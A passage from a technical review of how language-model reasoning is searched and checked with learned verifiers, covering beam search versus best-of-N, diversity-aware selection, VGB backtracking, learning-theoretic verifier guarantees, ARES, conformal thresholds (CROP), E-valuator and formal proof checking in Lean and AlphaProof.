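| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no training on that level | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search usually lost more on the harder problems, where it should save the most work. It also had the advantage of more computation, because it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept, and Yu and colleagues matched the number of finished solutions rather than the amount of generated text.

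To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the value model, generated 64 candidates at each step and kept eight. They counted a partial solution as viable if any of its sampled continuations (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the language model had produced viable partial solutions at some step and the verifier had led the search to drop them all. In the rest, the language model had failed to produce any. They didn't repeat this analysis for the process reward model.

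They also varied the number of candidates at the first step, up to 256. With larger pools, more problems had a viable candidate, but the verifier's success at selecting one improved only slightly, leveled off or fell. Systematic errors would produce roughly this pattern, whereas independent noise would usually matter less as viable candidates became more numerous.

Coverage is a demanding measure for guided search because it rewards variety, which a search gives up when it concentrates on one promising approach. Coverage rewards variety even if nobody can tell which of the 32 solutions is right, so it is the appropriate measure when an exact test can recognize a correct solution, as in formal proof. If a user needs a single answer, something still has to choose it, and a verifier that scores partial solutions wrongly may also score finished ones wrongly.

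### Tree search and best-of-N

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured single answers instead. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems, from school arithmetic to AIME. Their baseline was best-of-N, which samples complete solutions and keeps the highest-scoring one. The table gives the average accuracy over all sets and the total amount of text generated.

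| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7 | 82 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 proposals per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 proposals per step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

No tree search significantly beat best-of-N, and most used more compute. Increasing the greedy search from six proposals to 20 more than tripled its compute without improving its accuracy. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a final answer on only 53% of problems.

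One set of science questions lowered Monte Carlo tree search's average. Tree search scored 31.7% on that set, while best-of-N scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-N 72.6%, though tree search generated 11 times as much text. This version of tree search uses only the scores of completed solutions, which were the verifier's most reliable. The verifier's scores had a correlation with correctness of about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike the verifier's training data.

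The verifier's mistakes still affected best-of-N. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the verifier failed to select an available correct answer on about 7% of problems. But a mistake at the end affects only the final choice, whereas an early mistake in a tree search determines which solutions the model can write.

### When more search helps

Later results are mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model judges an agent's possible actions, and the agent's success rate rose steadily as it sampled more actions per step. Going from one action to nine raised the success rate by 7 points to 55.7% on TauBench and by 4.5 points to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, both tests of agents that use software tools.

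The effect of a larger search seems to depend a good deal on whether the verifier suits the task. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), beam search on olympiad problems and science questions, which were outside the verifier's training domain, got worse as its budget grew. Sampling-based methods were steadier. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested a 72-billion-parameter mathematics verifier on data analysis, where the accuracy of beam search fell from 33.6% to 30.9% and then rose to 32.4% as the search grew. A verifier trained for data analysis did better at every budget.

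*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports similar evidence from models that learn to program from their own solutions. It compares a strict check on the training solutions with a looser one. The strict check with eight candidates per problem beat the looser check with 32 by 1.8 points. With equal numbers of candidates, its advantage grew from 2.1 points at eight to 3.4 at 32, so extra sampling helped more with the strict check.

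In Joo and Klabjan's own experiments, ordinary beam search did better with 64 parallel solutions than with 16 in all eight combinations of language model and problem set, though it usually beat best-of-N by little or not at all.

### Keeping different candidates

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep candidates that differ from each other. Their program chooses a fixed number of partial solutions so as to maximize

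total score − *B* × √(sum of all pairwise similarities)

The sum includes each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1. If a beam keeps four identical candidates, the sum is 16 and the penalty is 4*B*, compared with a sum of 4 and a penalty of 2*B* for four completely different ones. The program measures similarity using the verifier's internal representation of the text.

Joo and Klabjan prove that if the verifier makes similar errors on similar texts, in a precise mathematical sense, this penalty equals the largest possible error in the group's total score. The program therefore chooses the group with the best worst-case value. Calculating *B* requires the true scores, which the program doesn't have, so it estimates *B* from how much the scores vary within each solution.

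They tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Their method was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. These are the results on 500 MATH problems:

| Language model and number of parallel solutions | Best-of-N (%) | Ordinary beam search (%) | Beam search with diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
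| Qwen, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The reported average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search are relative, and low scores on AIME inflate them. Going from 4.4% to 8.9% there counts as an improvement of about 100%. The gains of 0.6 to 4.4 points in the table give a better idea of the benefit, which is still good for a method that needs no training and adds only about 0.3% to the running time.

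Yu and colleagues tried a cruder way to get variety, selecting candidates at random with a preference for high scores. On MATH, this raised the share of steps at which the search kept a viable candidate by 2.8 to 6.1 points. The gain was largest when the preference was weakest and selection was close to uniform, probably because the top eight candidates were often similar, while eight random ones covered more approaches. The researchers measured the effect only on individual selections, so it isn't clear how many more problems a full search would solve.

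### Using doubt about the score

A program can also estimate which scores are unreliable. Song and colleagues score each candidate repeatedly with parts of the verifier switched off. If a candidate's scores vary a lot but are high enough to compete with those of other candidates, the program rescores it more times before deciding whether to extend it. Rescoring is fairly quick, since writing one new step takes as long as about 18 scoring passes.

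They support this with two theoretical results. In the first, a search that relies on single scores loses accuracy in proportion to the number of steps. In the second, a search that averages more and more scores as it proceeds loses only about √(*T* ln *T*) after *T* steps. The second result assumes that the average is unbiased, meaning that it would approach the true value with enough scores, so the result doesn't cover systematic mistakes. If every version of the verifier overrates the same wrong step, averaging increases the program's confidence in the error.

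In experiments with language models of at most 8 billion parameters, the method beat best-of-N and ordinary beam search on MATH and AIME with up to 256 candidate solutions. This suggests that a useful share of the verifier's mistakes show up as variation between scores, at least for small models.

### What a perfect verifier would save

Dropping the verifier would avoid its mistakes, but it could make some problems impractical to solve. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts how many times a program must call a language model to produce a text that meets some condition. In its simplest example, each call returns a random 0 or 1, and the program needs a string of *D* zeros. If the program checks only complete strings, it needs an average of *D* × 2ᴰ calls. With a perfect verifier for partial strings, it can reject each wrong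 digit immediately and needs an average of only 2*D*. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls without the verifier and 40 with it.

They also prove that, for some tasks, every method without a perfect verifier needs at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls on average. A perfect verifier accepts exactly those partial texts that can still be extended to an acceptable text.

Even a perfect verifier can distort how often the program produces each acceptable text. Suppose a string of three random binary digits is acceptable if it contains at least one 0. Seven strings qualify, so an unbiased program would produce each one 1/7 of the time. With step-by-step checking, the verifier accepts every digit unless the text so far is 11, when it rejects a 1 and the program must write 0. The string 110 therefore appears 1/4 of the time and each of the others 1/8. This happens because the program chooses the first two digits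 with equal probability, regardless of how many acceptable strings each choice leaves.

Botta and colleagues then let the program backtrack by erasing the last few tokens and rewriting them whenever a trained verifier rejected the text. They tested this on strings of brackets, starting from openings that the language model had previously completed incorrectly. Accuracy rose from 33% to 92% when the program could backtrack up to four times, erasing six tokens each time. They also had a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model write test cases for Python functions. Backtracking raised the share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a verifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%, so the benefit came from the trained verifier's scores and not from rewriting alone.

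### Backtracking at random

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents VGB, a method that uses backtracking to correct for verifier errors and can be analyzed mathematically. VGB aims to sample from a target distribution instead of finding the highest-scoring answer. When the final check only accepts or rejects an answer, the target is the language model's own distribution over answers, restricted to those the check accepts.

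A verifier can help a program reach this target if it estimates the chance that a partial text will lead to an accepted answer. If the estimates are exact, the program can write one token at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to

language model's probability × verifier's estimate for the longer text

Another of their examples shows how small errors in the estimates can build up. A model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the check accepts any string without a c. Suppose the verifier overestimates by 10% whenever the latest letter is an a. The program then writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, far outside the normal variation of about 50. All the strings still pass the check, but their distribution is badly wrong.

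VGB adds the possibility of going back. At each turn, the program stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves at random, using these weights:

- **Erase the last token:** the verifier's estimate for the current text.
- **Add a particular token:** the language model's probability of that token, times the verifier's estimate for the longer text.

With the verifier that overrates a, the moves have these probabilities in the middle of a string:

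| Current text ends in | Erase | Add a | Add b | Add c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 49% | 27% | 24% | 0% |
| a | 51% | 26% | 23% | 0% |

The inflated estimate makes the program slightly too likely to add an a, but also slightly too likely to erase it afterward, because the same estimate appears in both weights. The two effects cancel in the long run. At a complete string, the program can only stay or erase the last letter, and the estimate comes from the exact final check. The program's long-run chance of being at a particular complete string is therefore proportional to the language model's probability of that string times the result of the check. Errors in the estimates for partial strings affect how long the program takes to reach these proportions, but not the proportions themselves.

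Their first theorem bounds the running time, assuming that the final check is exact and that every intermediate estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value. If that factor is 2, a true chance of 0.2 could receive any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4. For a text of *H* tokens, the program needs roughly *H*² moves to get as close as desired to the target distribution. It may then have only an incomplete text and need to start again, which raises the total to about *H*³. Rohatgi and colleagues say that a known modification reduces this to *H*².

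*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) proves a related limit. A program that can only query approximate probabilities cannot guarantee a close match to the target if the number of queries grows more slowly than the square of the text's length.

The assumption about the estimates is strong. Because it concerns ratios, it requires the verifier to give exactly 0 to every partial text that has no chance of success and a nonzero score to all others. A single confident false acceptance or false rejection violates it.

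A second theorem allows large errors on some texts if the ratios are close enough to 1 on average, and it doesn't require an exact final check. The average is over partial texts from the target distribution, so severe underestimates of good texts must still be rare. The guarantee is also much weaker. It only limits how far VGB's probability for most good answers can fall below the target's, and the limit can be very loose. For 100 tokens, estimates within a factor of 2 on average and a failure rate of 10%, VGB's probability for a good answer could be 192,000 times too small.

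Neither theorem guarantees valid steps. If the final check looks only at the answer, the target includes every solution with the right answer. ProcessBench showed that on hard problems, many of those solutions contain a wrong step. If VGB matched its target perfectly, it would produce these flawed solutions at the same rate as the model it started from. Its steps would be valid only if the final check examined them and rejected every invalid one.

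Rohatgi and colleagues' experiments are small, and none involves mathematical proof. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths more closely than step-by-step sampling did (an error of 70 against 92), but the test cases were about equally varied. VGB also beat the usual method at writing coherent sentences without the letter "e". Most of these gains required more computation. In later work, *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies a version of VGB to image generation and to planning for several robots, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a broader family of random processes that can return to earlier states.

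### Stronger models

Tests of these effects on the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. Yu and colleagues and Cinquin and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models that were already modest when they published. Joo and Klabjan's paper dates from August 2026, but they chose weak language models so that the search would include many bad candidates alongside some good ones.

A stronger language model should reduce the problem on a given task, because more of its proposals are viable. In the example with Gaussian noise, raising the number of viable candidates from one to 16 out of 32 would make a wrong choice unlikely with the same verifier. But people also give stronger models harder and longer problems, where viable candidates may again be rare and each solution has more steps at which the search can lose them. A stronger prover may also make subtler mistakes, as DeepSeek's did. We can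 therefore infer little from the 2025 percentages about how a current model would do, though any search that selects by an imperfect score will still favor candidates whose scores are too high.

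## What can be guaranteed when the verifier is learned?

Researchers have proved several kinds of guarantee for learned verifiers, but most cover only reasoning that resembles the examples used to train or calibrate the verifier. A search that revises a step until it passes can soon produce reasoning unlike those examples. The guarantees that hold for unlimited attempts require strong assumptions, above all that the candidates training can choose from include a perfect verifier.

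### Accuracy on familiar reasoning

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) treats training as choosing from a fixed set of candidate verifiers, *H*. Each candidate takes a problem and the solution so far, and outputs "yes" or "no" to classify the latest step as valid or invalid. To check a whole solution, a program runs the verifier after every step and reports the first "no" as the first error.

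What they call a simple verifier learns from solutions drawn at random from some distribution, each labeled with its first wrong step, if it has one. They assume that one candidate in *H* is perfect, and training picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate will misjudge no more than a fraction ε of new solutions from the same distribution, provided that the number of training solutions is at least

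(1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 100 × (13.8 + 3.0), or about 1,700 solutions. A candidate that misjudges more than 1% of solutions agrees with all 1,700 labels with probability at most 0.99¹⁷⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 million. With a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate matches every label is at most about 4%.

The 1% is measured over whole solutions. A solution counts as misjudged if the verifier is wrong about any step up to and including the first error. The guarantee therefore avoids the problem of combining step scores into a proof score.

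A million candidates is very few compared with the number of possible settings of a neural network. A network with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 1.6 billion possible settings, so the formula would require about 110 billion labeled solutions. Balcan and colleagues also prove a version for infinite sets of candidates, based on a measure of the set's flexibility called the VC dimension. In practice, networks often learn from far less data than such worst-case formulas require, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting a network trained on less data than its formula requires.

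The guarantee also holds only on average. If 1% of the solutions in the distribution contain a particular fallacy, the verifier can accept every one of them and still meet its target. Balcan and colleagues point out that a reasoner will naturally replace a rejected step and try again. Because the verifier's feedback shaped the revised solution, it no longer comes from the training distribution, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The risk is greatest on problems that the prover can't solve, because every solution the verifier accepts there is wrong, however small ε is. A program that retries until a solution is accepted will return the first such mistake.

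### Rejecting every faulty solution

Balcan and colleagues' trustable verifiers are meant to withstand a prover that keeps revising a step until it is accepted. On all but a fraction ε of problems, a trustable verifier accepts every reference solution and rejects any other solution at the first step that departs from the references. This guarantee covers all possible solutions to those problems, not just likely ones, so a prover can't get a faulty solution accepted however many times it revises a step.

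Training such a verifier requires a reference solver that supplies every solution that counts as correct for each training problem. A program then creates the wrong examples by adding, at each point in each reference solution, every possible step that no reference solution takes there. Any faulty solution must depart from the reference solutions at some step, and the training data include every such departure. The number needed is the same as before, but it now counts problems instead of examples, so about 1,700 problems are enough for a million candidates.

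The price is considerable:

- Somebody has to provide the reference solver, and each problem must have few enough correct solutions to list.
- The set of possible steps must be finite, and small enough to go through. If each step is one of 10,000 tokens, a single 200-token solution already produces about 2 million wrong examples. If each step is a whole sentence, no program could list the alternatives.
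- One candidate in *H* must agree with the references exactly.
- The verifier may reject a perfectly valid proof because it isn't one of the references. EntailmentBank's exact-match scoring has the same fault, but here it is part of the verifier.

The guarantee also applies only to problems drawn from the training distribution, and it doesn't cover the remaining 1% of those, where a persistent search may well find a faulty solution that passes. A backward search like Entailer's, which generates its own statements to prove, would keep giving the verifier problems that were not drawn from that distribution.

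If each problem has just one reference solution, a program can use a trustable verifier to find that solution. It tries possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, then does the same for the second step, and so on. Such a verifier checks relevance as well as validity, because it rejects valid steps that do not lead to a solution. Learning one is therefore about as hard as learning to prove.

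A weaker version only has to reject a faulty solution by the time it is complete. This restores the usual situation, in which checking a solution is easier than finding one. Balcan and colleagues give the example of logical formulas that are true under exactly one assignment of true or false to their variables. A program can easily test a complete assignment, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient program can find the right one for every such formula.

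### One correct proof per problem

Most interesting problems have too many proofs to list. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a learner that sees one random correct proof of each training problem and no incorrect ones. Their algorithm keeps every verifier in *H* that accepts all the example proofs, and accepts a new proof only if all of those verifiers do. If *H* contains a perfect verifier, the algorithm always keeps it, so the combined verifier never accepts a faulty proof of any problem, however the search found it.

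The algorithm pays for this in data. If the verifier may reject a fraction η of the correct proofs on most problems, their proof needs

(|*H*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

examples. The size of *H* now enters directly instead of through its logarithm. With a million candidates, the same ε and δ as before, and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 690 million proofs.

A cleverer algorithm couldn't avoid this in general. Suppose a single problem's possible solutions fall into a million equal groups, one of which is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects one group and accepts the rest. A correct proof then shows only that its own group isn't the faulty one. After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups could still be faulty. A verifier that has to accept half of the correct proofs must accept some from at least 250,000 of these groups, so it has at least a one in three chance of accepting a faulty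 proof.

The difficulty disappears for some sets of candidates. Suppose every step uses one of 20 possible axioms, and each candidate allows a different subset of them. There are again about a million candidates, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates. The learner simply allows the axioms it has seen in correct proofs. This works because the overlap of any two candidates is itself a candidate. Nobody knows whether anything similar holds for a language model that judges English sentences.

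*Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes the same gap for a verifier that learns by finding out after each verdict whether it was right. If it may make both kinds of error, it can follow the majority of the candidate verifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so with a million candidates it makes at most about 20 mistakes. If it must never accept a faulty step, it can be forced into 999,999 mistakes, all of them rejections of valid reasoning. These limits hold wherever the steps come from, so the steps could come from a search. But the verifier must learn the truth after every verdict, and a search can't provide that.

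### ARES and the trustworthiness of earlier steps

These theorems describe how much data training would need, so they don't help much with a model that is already trained. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from any model that estimates how likely some premises are to entail a conclusion. Its method, ARES, addresses a problem with long solutions. If the model is given all the earlier claims and one of them is wrong, a later claim can look fine because it follows from the wrong one.

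ARES samples which earlier claims to trust:

1. Keep each given fact with a fixed probability, which was 0.95 in the experiments.
2. Have the model estimate the probability that the claims kept so far entail the next claim.
3. Keep that claim as a premise with the same probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the solution, then repeat the whole procedure many times and average the estimates for each claim.

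Suppose the first derived claim scores 0.4, and the second scores 0.95 when the first is among the premises and 0.05 when it isn't. The second claim's average score will be close to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. The minimum rule in NLProofS would give 0.4. ARES gets a similar result without needing a list of the premises each step uses, and free-form solutions rarely provide one.

The theorem says how many samples are needed. For *m* derived claims, all the averages will be within ε of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

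ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

For 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 samples. Increasing the steps to 100 raises the number only to about 415, but reducing the error to 0.01 raises it to about 30,000. The program can reuse the model's answer when the same combination of claims recurs, and in the experiments it needed only 3% to 31% of the samples the theory requires.

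The exact value in this theorem is the entailment model's own average over all combinations of earlier claims. If the model is wrongly certain that "human activity can harm an ecosystem" entails "human activity will harm an ecosystem", ARES will estimate that certainty accurately. You et al. acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the entailment model.

Dividing δ by 1,000 is enough to extend the guarantee about sampling error from one candidate solution to 1,000, and this only raises the number of samples needed from 300 to about 645. But the search will still favor solutions that the model scores too highly, and the theorem does not limit that effect.

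You et al. tested ARES with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the entailment model. The table compares ARES with two other methods that use the same model. One assumes all earlier claims are true, and the other evaluates the whole solution at once. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

| Test | ARES | Trusting all earlier claims | Judging the whole solution |
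|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees, synthetic rules | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
| DeltaBench, long solutions | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
| PRMBench, mathematics | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| CaptainCookRecipes, cooking steps | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |

Weiqiu You and colleagues built ClaimTrees to contain errors that carry into later steps. In one example, a solution derives SG from AZ with a rule that doesn't exist, then uses a real rule to derive C6 from SG. ARES gave both steps a score of 0, while the version that trusts earlier claims gave the second step a 1. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89 or above and the other methods fell to between 30 and 40.

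On the mathematics test, ARES did no better than judging the whole solution. When You et al. used Qwen's process reward model to judge entailment, ARES scored 73.6, slightly below the 74.9 that the model scored by itself. They explain that errors spread less in natural data, and that annotators don't always mark the later steps as wrong. ARES's large gain on ClaimTrees is real, but that test isolates the problem ARES was designed to solve.

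### Setting a threshold from labeled solutions

Conformal methods instead leave the verifier unchanged and use labeled cases to choose a threshold that limits the error rate on new ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) applies this idea to individual claims, removing doubtful ones while ensuring that the rest still make sense together. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the opening part of a solution. Its method, CROP, keeps the steps before the first doubtful one and sends the rest for review or repair.

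CROP needs a risk score for each step, where higher means more doubtful, and a set of *n* solutions with labeled errors. For any threshold, it can count how many of these solutions would have an error in the part it keeps. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of such failures) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the kept part of a new solution contains an error is then at most α. With 199 labeled solutions and α = 0.05, CROP allows nine failures, because (1 + 9)/200 is exactly 0.05.

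This works because of how the solutions rank by breaking point, the lowest threshold at which CROP would keep an error in a solution. At the chosen threshold, at most nine of the 199 solutions have reached their breaking points. If CROP also keeps an error in the new solution, that solution's breaking point must be among the 10 lowest of the 200. If the new solution is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, the probability of this is at most 10/200, or 5%.

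That condition, called exchangeability, is the main assumption. The steps within a solution can depend on each other in any way, and the verifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. CROP keeps steps as long as the highest risk so far is below the threshold, which is the minimum rule expressed in terms of risk instead of score. It therefore gives the minimum rule a cutoff with a known error rate, which NLProofS lacks.

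In one example, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The solution correctly calculates that he started with 90 cards and has 32 water cards left, but then gives the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156. CROP kept the steps before it, and a second model continued from there to the right answer, that 33% of the cards are water cards.

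Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six sets of solutions with a target of 5%. The table compares random risk scores with scores based on Qwen's process reward model, alone or combined with other features.

| Solutions | Steps kept, random scores (%) | Error rate (%) | Steps kept, process reward model (%) | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.0 | 4.6 | 97.5 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 27.2 | 4.3 | 81.7 | 5.1 |
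| PRM800K | 20.5 | 5.4 | 89.5 | 4.6 |
| ProcessBench | 9.8 | 4.9 | 46.7 | 4.5 |
| PRMBench | 8.7 | 4.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 2.5 | 4.3 | 28.1 | 5.1 |

Even random scores met the target, apart from chance variation. A better verifier only lets CROP keep more steps. A verifier that ranks steps better doesn't always do this, because a single valid step with a high risk score near the beginning cuts off everything after it. On GSM8K, adding other features to the process reward model slightly improved its ranking of steps, but the share of steps kept fell from 82% to 63%.

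### Testing the assumption

Cheung and colleagues deliberately broke exchangeability by setting the threshold on arithmetic problems and applying it to GSM8K. The error rate rose to 14.8%, nearly three times the target, although both sets contain simple problems solved by a Llama model. In the other direction the error rate was 5.1%, but the theorem didn't guarantee that result.

The guarantee can hold overall but fail for part of the data. With the usual calibration, the error rate was 2.8% for solutions of two to five steps and 9.7% for those of 10 or more. In arithmetic, the error rate rose from about 2% on the easier problems to 7.3% on the hardest. Someone who used CROP mainly for long solutions or hard problems would therefore get more errors than promised. Separate thresholds for each length would help, if there were enough labeled solutions of each length.

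Among solutions that contained an error, CROP kept the error in about 30% to 38%. Across all solutions, the rate was still close to 5% because only 14% of the arithmetic and GSM8K solutions contained an error. If a prover attempted harder problems and half of its solutions were wrong, the same threshold could let errors through in about one solution in six, even if the verifier detected errors as well as before.

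The PRM800K result may also be fragile. A model given only surface features, such as the length and position of each step, kept 89.0% of the steps there, almost as many as the process reward model. Labelers in that collection usually stopped at the first bad step, so a step's position is probably a strong clue to whether it is wrong, whereas solutions in ordinary use don't end at their first mistake.

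### Checking after every step

CROP works on a finished solution. To stop a failing run early, a program that monitors an agent must test the scores again after every action, and every test is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) describe a test that remains valid however many times the program applies it.

After each step *t*, the program computes

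*M*ₜ = (probability of the scores so far if the run will fail) / (probability of the scores so far if it will succeed)

The ratio starts at 1 and rises as the scores look more like those of failed runs. In a successful run, its expected value stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the program stops a run only when the ratio reaches 20, it will stop at most 5% of successful runs, whatever their length.

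This requires the exact probabilities, which nobody knows. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio with a simple trained model and use labeled runs to set the alarm level. They record the highest estimated ratio in each successful run, then choose a level that few of those values exceed. For a target of 5%, their method needs at least 116 successful runs, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

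They also show why calibrated scores can't replace such a test. Suppose 99,000 runs score 0.005, 1,000 score 0.5, and both scores exactly match the true success rates. Then 495 of the low-scoring runs and 500 of the others would succeed if allowed to finish. A program that stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success would lose 495 of those 995 successes, or about half.

On HotpotQA with a target of 40%, stopping runs by the raw score caught 84% of the failures but also stopped 60% of the successful runs. E-valuator caught 78% of the failures and stopped 31% of the successful ones.

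The guarantee limits how often successful runs are rejected, so it doesn't ensure that accepted runs are sound. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the two hypotheses, which would instead limit the share of failing runs that are accepted. Even then, a run counts as successful if its final output is correct, whether or not its steps are valid. The test also accounts for repeated checks of one run, but not for repeated runs.

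### Trying until something passes

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses the term "selection inflation" for the added risk of picking from many candidates. In its example, a verifier tests each proposed action with a separate noisy measurement, so every bad proposal is another chance for a false acceptance. Retrying with equally bad proposals would not add to the risk if all the tests used the same measurement, because the proposals would pass or fail together.

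If the number of attempts is fixed in advance, the simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among them. For 64 attempts and a total of 5%, each attempt gets about 0.08%. A simple verifier would then need about 21,500 training solutions for a million candidates, and CROP would need at least 1,279 labeled solutions before it could keep anything. A program with no limit on attempts could give attempt *k* a share of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%. For the hundredth attempt, CROP would need about 202,000 labeled solutions.

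This works for fresh attempts, because the prover could have written all of them before the verifier saw any. It fails when the prover revises a step in response to a rejection, because the labeled solutions don't represent the revised ones, and allotting each attempt a smaller share of the error doesn't fix that.

A better remedy for revisions is to calibrate the whole search. A program runs the search on each calibration problem, with all its retries and revisions, and people label only the final solution. The conformal argument then applies to these solutions, provided that new problems are like the calibration problems and the search doesn't change. Doubling the number of attempts, for example, would require a new calibration.

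Gu, Partovi Nia and Yu (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, do something similar for final answers. Their program samples several solutions to a problem, takes a weighted vote on their answers, and declines to answer if the vote is too uncertain. They calibrate the cutoff for the vote as a whole, so the guarantee accounts for the choice among solutions. On GSM8K, the program declined fewer than 5% of problems and got 90.1% of the others right. An ordinary majority vote, which answered every problem, got 82.3% right. The method kept the expected rate of confident wrong answers below 10%.

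An answer key is enough to label final answers as right or wrong. To label the steps as valid or invalid, somebody would have to read each solution the search returned and find any errors in it. These solutions are hard to label because the search selected them for their high verifier scores.

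## What changes when a formal proof checker has the last word?

When a proof checker such as Lean makes the final decision, a bad score can waste time or make the search miss a proof, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one. This removes the main weakness of searches like the one in NLProofS, though only for statements in a formal language. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant and that the checker has no bugs a prover could exploit.

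### Scores set the order and the checker decides

A Lean user writes a theorem as code and proves it with commands called tactics. Lean expands these commands into a fully explicit proof, and a core component called the kernel checks that proof against fixed rules. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), users can trust the result as far as they trust the kernel's code.

A language model can propose tactics and a learned score can choose which unfinished proof to continue, but neither affects whether the kernel accepts a given proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, prove a general version of this for a program in which a model offers candidate proofs one at a time and an exact check tests each. The program answers "yes" at the first success or "no" after a fixed number of failures. A "yes" is always correct, however poor the model's guesses, but a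 "no" means only that none of these candidates passed. If no procedure can decide which statements are provable, as in ordinary arithmetic, the program wrongly answers "no" to infinitely many provable statements, and a better model can't change that. With no limit on attempts and a model that eventually lists every possible proof, the program would prove everything provable but run forever on the rest.

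With a learned verifier, every extra invalid step the search proposes is another chance of a false acceptance. An exact check accepts none of them, however many the search proposes. This holds even if the prover revises a rejected step until it passes, which undermined several of the guarantees for learned verifiers. The kernel's rules don't come from training examples, so they apply equally well to unfamiliar reasoning.

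### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

The 2020 system GPT-f set the pattern for this kind of search. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes a version in which a language model proposes several next steps and Isabelle, another proof assistant, runs each one and returns either a new proof state or an error. The program always extends the unexplored state with the highest score, the sum of the log probabilities of the steps leading to it.

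Scoring a state by the product of its step probabilities biases the search toward shorter lines. A state reached by three steps with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.125, so the program would first extend a state reached by one unlikely step with a probability of 0.2. If the longer line was the right one, the program loses time and may miss the proof if its budget runs out.

In each round, the program in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* selects a set of open goals that would complete a proof if all of them were proved, tries tactics on them, and passes the updated values back up to the theorem. It uses both the critic's estimates and counts of how often it has visited each option to make the next selection.

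AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, also uses the checker for training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one network that translates ordinary mathematical problems into Lean and another that learns to prove them, with a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number of training problems as 80 million. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because a proof of the wrong theorem is still a valid proof. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates variants and trains on those before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three problems, including the hardest.

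### How VERITAS searches

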